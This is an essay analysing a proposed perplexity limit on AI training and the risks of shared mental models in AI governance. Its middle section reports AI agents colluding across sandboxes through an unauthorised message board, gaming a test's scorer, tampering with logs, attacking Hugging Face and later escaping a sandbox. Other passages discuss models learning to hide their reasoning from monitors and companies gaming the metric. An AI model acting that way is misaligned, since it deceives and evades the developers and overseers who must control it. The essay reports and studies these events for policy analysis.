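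Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress perplexity misses, using 19 models that anyone can download. The capability score of the best models rose by 13.3 points a year. Among models with equal perplexity, it rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% as fast. If the most advanced private models follow the same pattern, a perplexity limit would slow progress by about half at most. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into improvements that the limit didn't restrict.

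Kaplan expects that shift and thinks it could be dangerous, because more reinforcement learning could increase the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The OpenAI team found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Developers could therefore stay below the limit while their models became harder to monitor.

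Companies could also manipulate the score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could make subtler changes. Some might also have other purposes, so auditors would argue about whether the company had cheated.

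Even honest scores may not be comparable. Suppose models A and B both give a word a probability of 1/16, but A divides it into two tokens and B divides it into four. A's average loss per token is ln 16 ÷ 2, or 1.39, and B's is ln 16 ÷ 4, or 0.69. Their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the word equally well. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic closer to any limit. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test.

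A better version of the measure would still reflect one framing. Perplexity tracks how capable a model is becoming, which matters most to people who fear suddenly losing control of it. It does not show whether thieves could copy the model, whether hospitals are using it carelessly or whether governments still depend on their citizens. The crew at Three Mile Island had a similar problem when they used the water level in one tank to judge how much water covered the reactor core. A perplexity limit could draw money and attention away from other signs, although planners could still watch them.

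### How quickly planners could correct an agreed measure

The first reactions to the proposal are evidence against entrenchment. Pachocki himself named four weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the failure to count advances outside pretraining. Others published objections within two weeks, and one of the most detailed came from a competitor. Kaplan suggested also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers divide their computing power.

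But nobody had yet adopted the perplexity limit, so critics did not have to persuade anyone to abandon laws, contracts or monitoring systems built around it. Computing-power thresholds show what can happen after a measure is adopted. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, while companies were turning to other methods. Eight months later, California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, its law on advanced AI.

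According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing power than the threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. The threshold remains in place although much of the reasoning behind it no longer holds. Lawmakers may have kept it because it is easy to check, and Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI development. California requires officials to review the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Officials can use these provisions to make corrections, but they have to do so in time.

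Larsen and colleagues considered whether a perplexity limit might crowd out better rules. They concluded that the benefit of any real standard would probably outweigh this risk, because developers could add to the standard later. This is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the history of computing thresholds gives some reason for doubt.

Secrecy could slow correction further. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind them. If each company holds different evidence about what is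 going wrong, their joint planning will resemble a hidden-profile task in which the members have commercial reasons not to share their facts.

### A test at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

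The agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot".

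The incident contradicted the assumption that the sandboxes would keep the agents apart. Assessing the danger by studying one agent at a time would not have revealed what happened when hundreds cooperated. A perplexity score would not have revealed it either, because it describes a single model, not what many copies of it do together.

The incident may not have contradicted a whole framing. *AI 2027* had already described copies of an AI working together against their developers, and in 2023 Greenblatt and colleagues had studied how copies of a model might collude. Researchers had imagined the danger, but OpenAI's sandboxes did not prevent it. British officials made a similar mistake after Exercise Alice, when they discussed quarantine but left it out of the national plan.

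People with different framings can also fit the incident into what they already believe. Someone who fears sudden loss of control can point to the secret cooperation. Someone who sees AI as normal technology can blame weak security and a badly designed test, both of which engineers know how to fix. Someone worried about state rivalry can see the incident as a demonstration of a new weapon. If all three thought such an incident equally likely, it should not change anyone's mind about which framing is best. The incident would have been more informative if each had written down beforehand how they expected agents in separate sandboxes to behave.

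Investigators published their report six weeks after the incident, faster than most public inquiries. But in September, another agent escaped from a training sandbox, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that its most advanced training now ran without live internet access. The company took the danger seriously enough to pause, but the changes it made after July had not prevented another escape within about ten weeks.

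A ten-week delay would be short in pandemic planning but may be long in AI development. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall by about 0.03 in that time, more than it used to fall in a year. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By the time it ended, the developer might be training a model with different abilities.

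### Where small teams stop being a guide

Most research on shared mental models concerns a few people with a common goal. The soldiers in Singapore wanted to finish the same course, and the pilots at Kegworth wanted to land the same aircraft. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and money, and the governments of the United States and China compete for power. We cannot predict what will happen if these institutions agree on a limit from a correlation between similar mental models and performance in infantry teams.

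Rivalry protects AI companies from some kinds of shared error. They have little reason to protect one another's pride, and a competitor may gain by exposing a flaw in a proposed rule. Janis's theory of groupthink therefore fits rival companies poorly, although it could still apply to the leadership of one company. But rivals might all prefer a measure that looks strict but leaves their most profitable work alone, as Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies.

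Institutions can also be slower to change than teams. An anaesthetist who realises that a breathing tube is blocked can clear it immediately. A company that changes its mind about a safety measure may need to rebuild its tests, retrain its staff and persuade regulators, and its competitors may refuse to follow. An institution also has no single mental model that researchers could score. For example, its safety team may understand a danger that its executives and government contacts do not.

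Competing organisations can still make correlated errors, for example if they rely on the same research, hire from one another and use similar tests.

Bénabou's model of denial may apply to rival companies too, since they would all suffer in a disaster. Suppose engineers at one company find strong evidence that their next model will be dangerous, but believe their rivals will build something similar anyway. Accepting the evidence would mean expecting a disaster they cannot prevent, which gives them a motive to explain the evidence away. If all the companies had a binding agreement to stop, accepting it would be less hopeless. On this argument, joint planning could make people more willing to correct a mistaken view of the risk, although nobody has tested this on AI companies.

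### The case for a common plan

A company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to those that continue. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Without such rules, each company might have an accurate mental model of the danger and still carry on because it expects the others to.

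Joint planning can also spread corrections. Operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from the earlier stuck valve at Davis-Besse what a high water level might mean, but they were never told. If one AI developer finds that agents can communicate between sandboxes, the others should be able to learn about it before their own agents do the same.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let w be the probability that the shared framing is wrong. G is the benefit of acting together if it is right, B is the benefit that remains even if it is wrong, and D is the harm caused by slower correction. A common plan is better on average than separate plans when:

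(1 − w)G + wB > wD

If D is greater than B, this means:

w < G / (G + D − B)

With invented values of 30 for G, 10 for B and 40 for D, the common plan is better as long as the chance of a wrong framing is below 50%. If regular reviews reduce D to 20, the common plan is better up to 75%. If D is no greater than B, the common plan is better at any probability, because the benefits that survive a wrong framing (B) at least make up for the delay (D).

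The possibility of human extinction could make D enormous if planners united behind the wrong precautions, but it could make G just as large if a common limit prevented companies from racing to build something they could not control. It therefore doesn't settle the question, since multiplying all the values by 1,000 leaves the threshold unchanged.

B and D depend more on what the plan contains than on how many institutions sign it. Agreed ways to report incidents, admit auditors and halt a dangerous training run would be useful under several framings, so they increase B. A fixed perplexity limit has a smaller B because it does little about misuse or gradual loss of influence. It also has a larger D if companies and governments defend it after better measures appear. Planners could reduce D by giving the limit an expiry date and having separate groups track other dangers.

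Leaders can change their position before a rule is fixed. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, but they also suggested limiting how fast AI capabilities grow each year. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than surrender human control. They have not yet had to decide whether to give up an agreed limit that competitors, auditors and governments had come to rely on.
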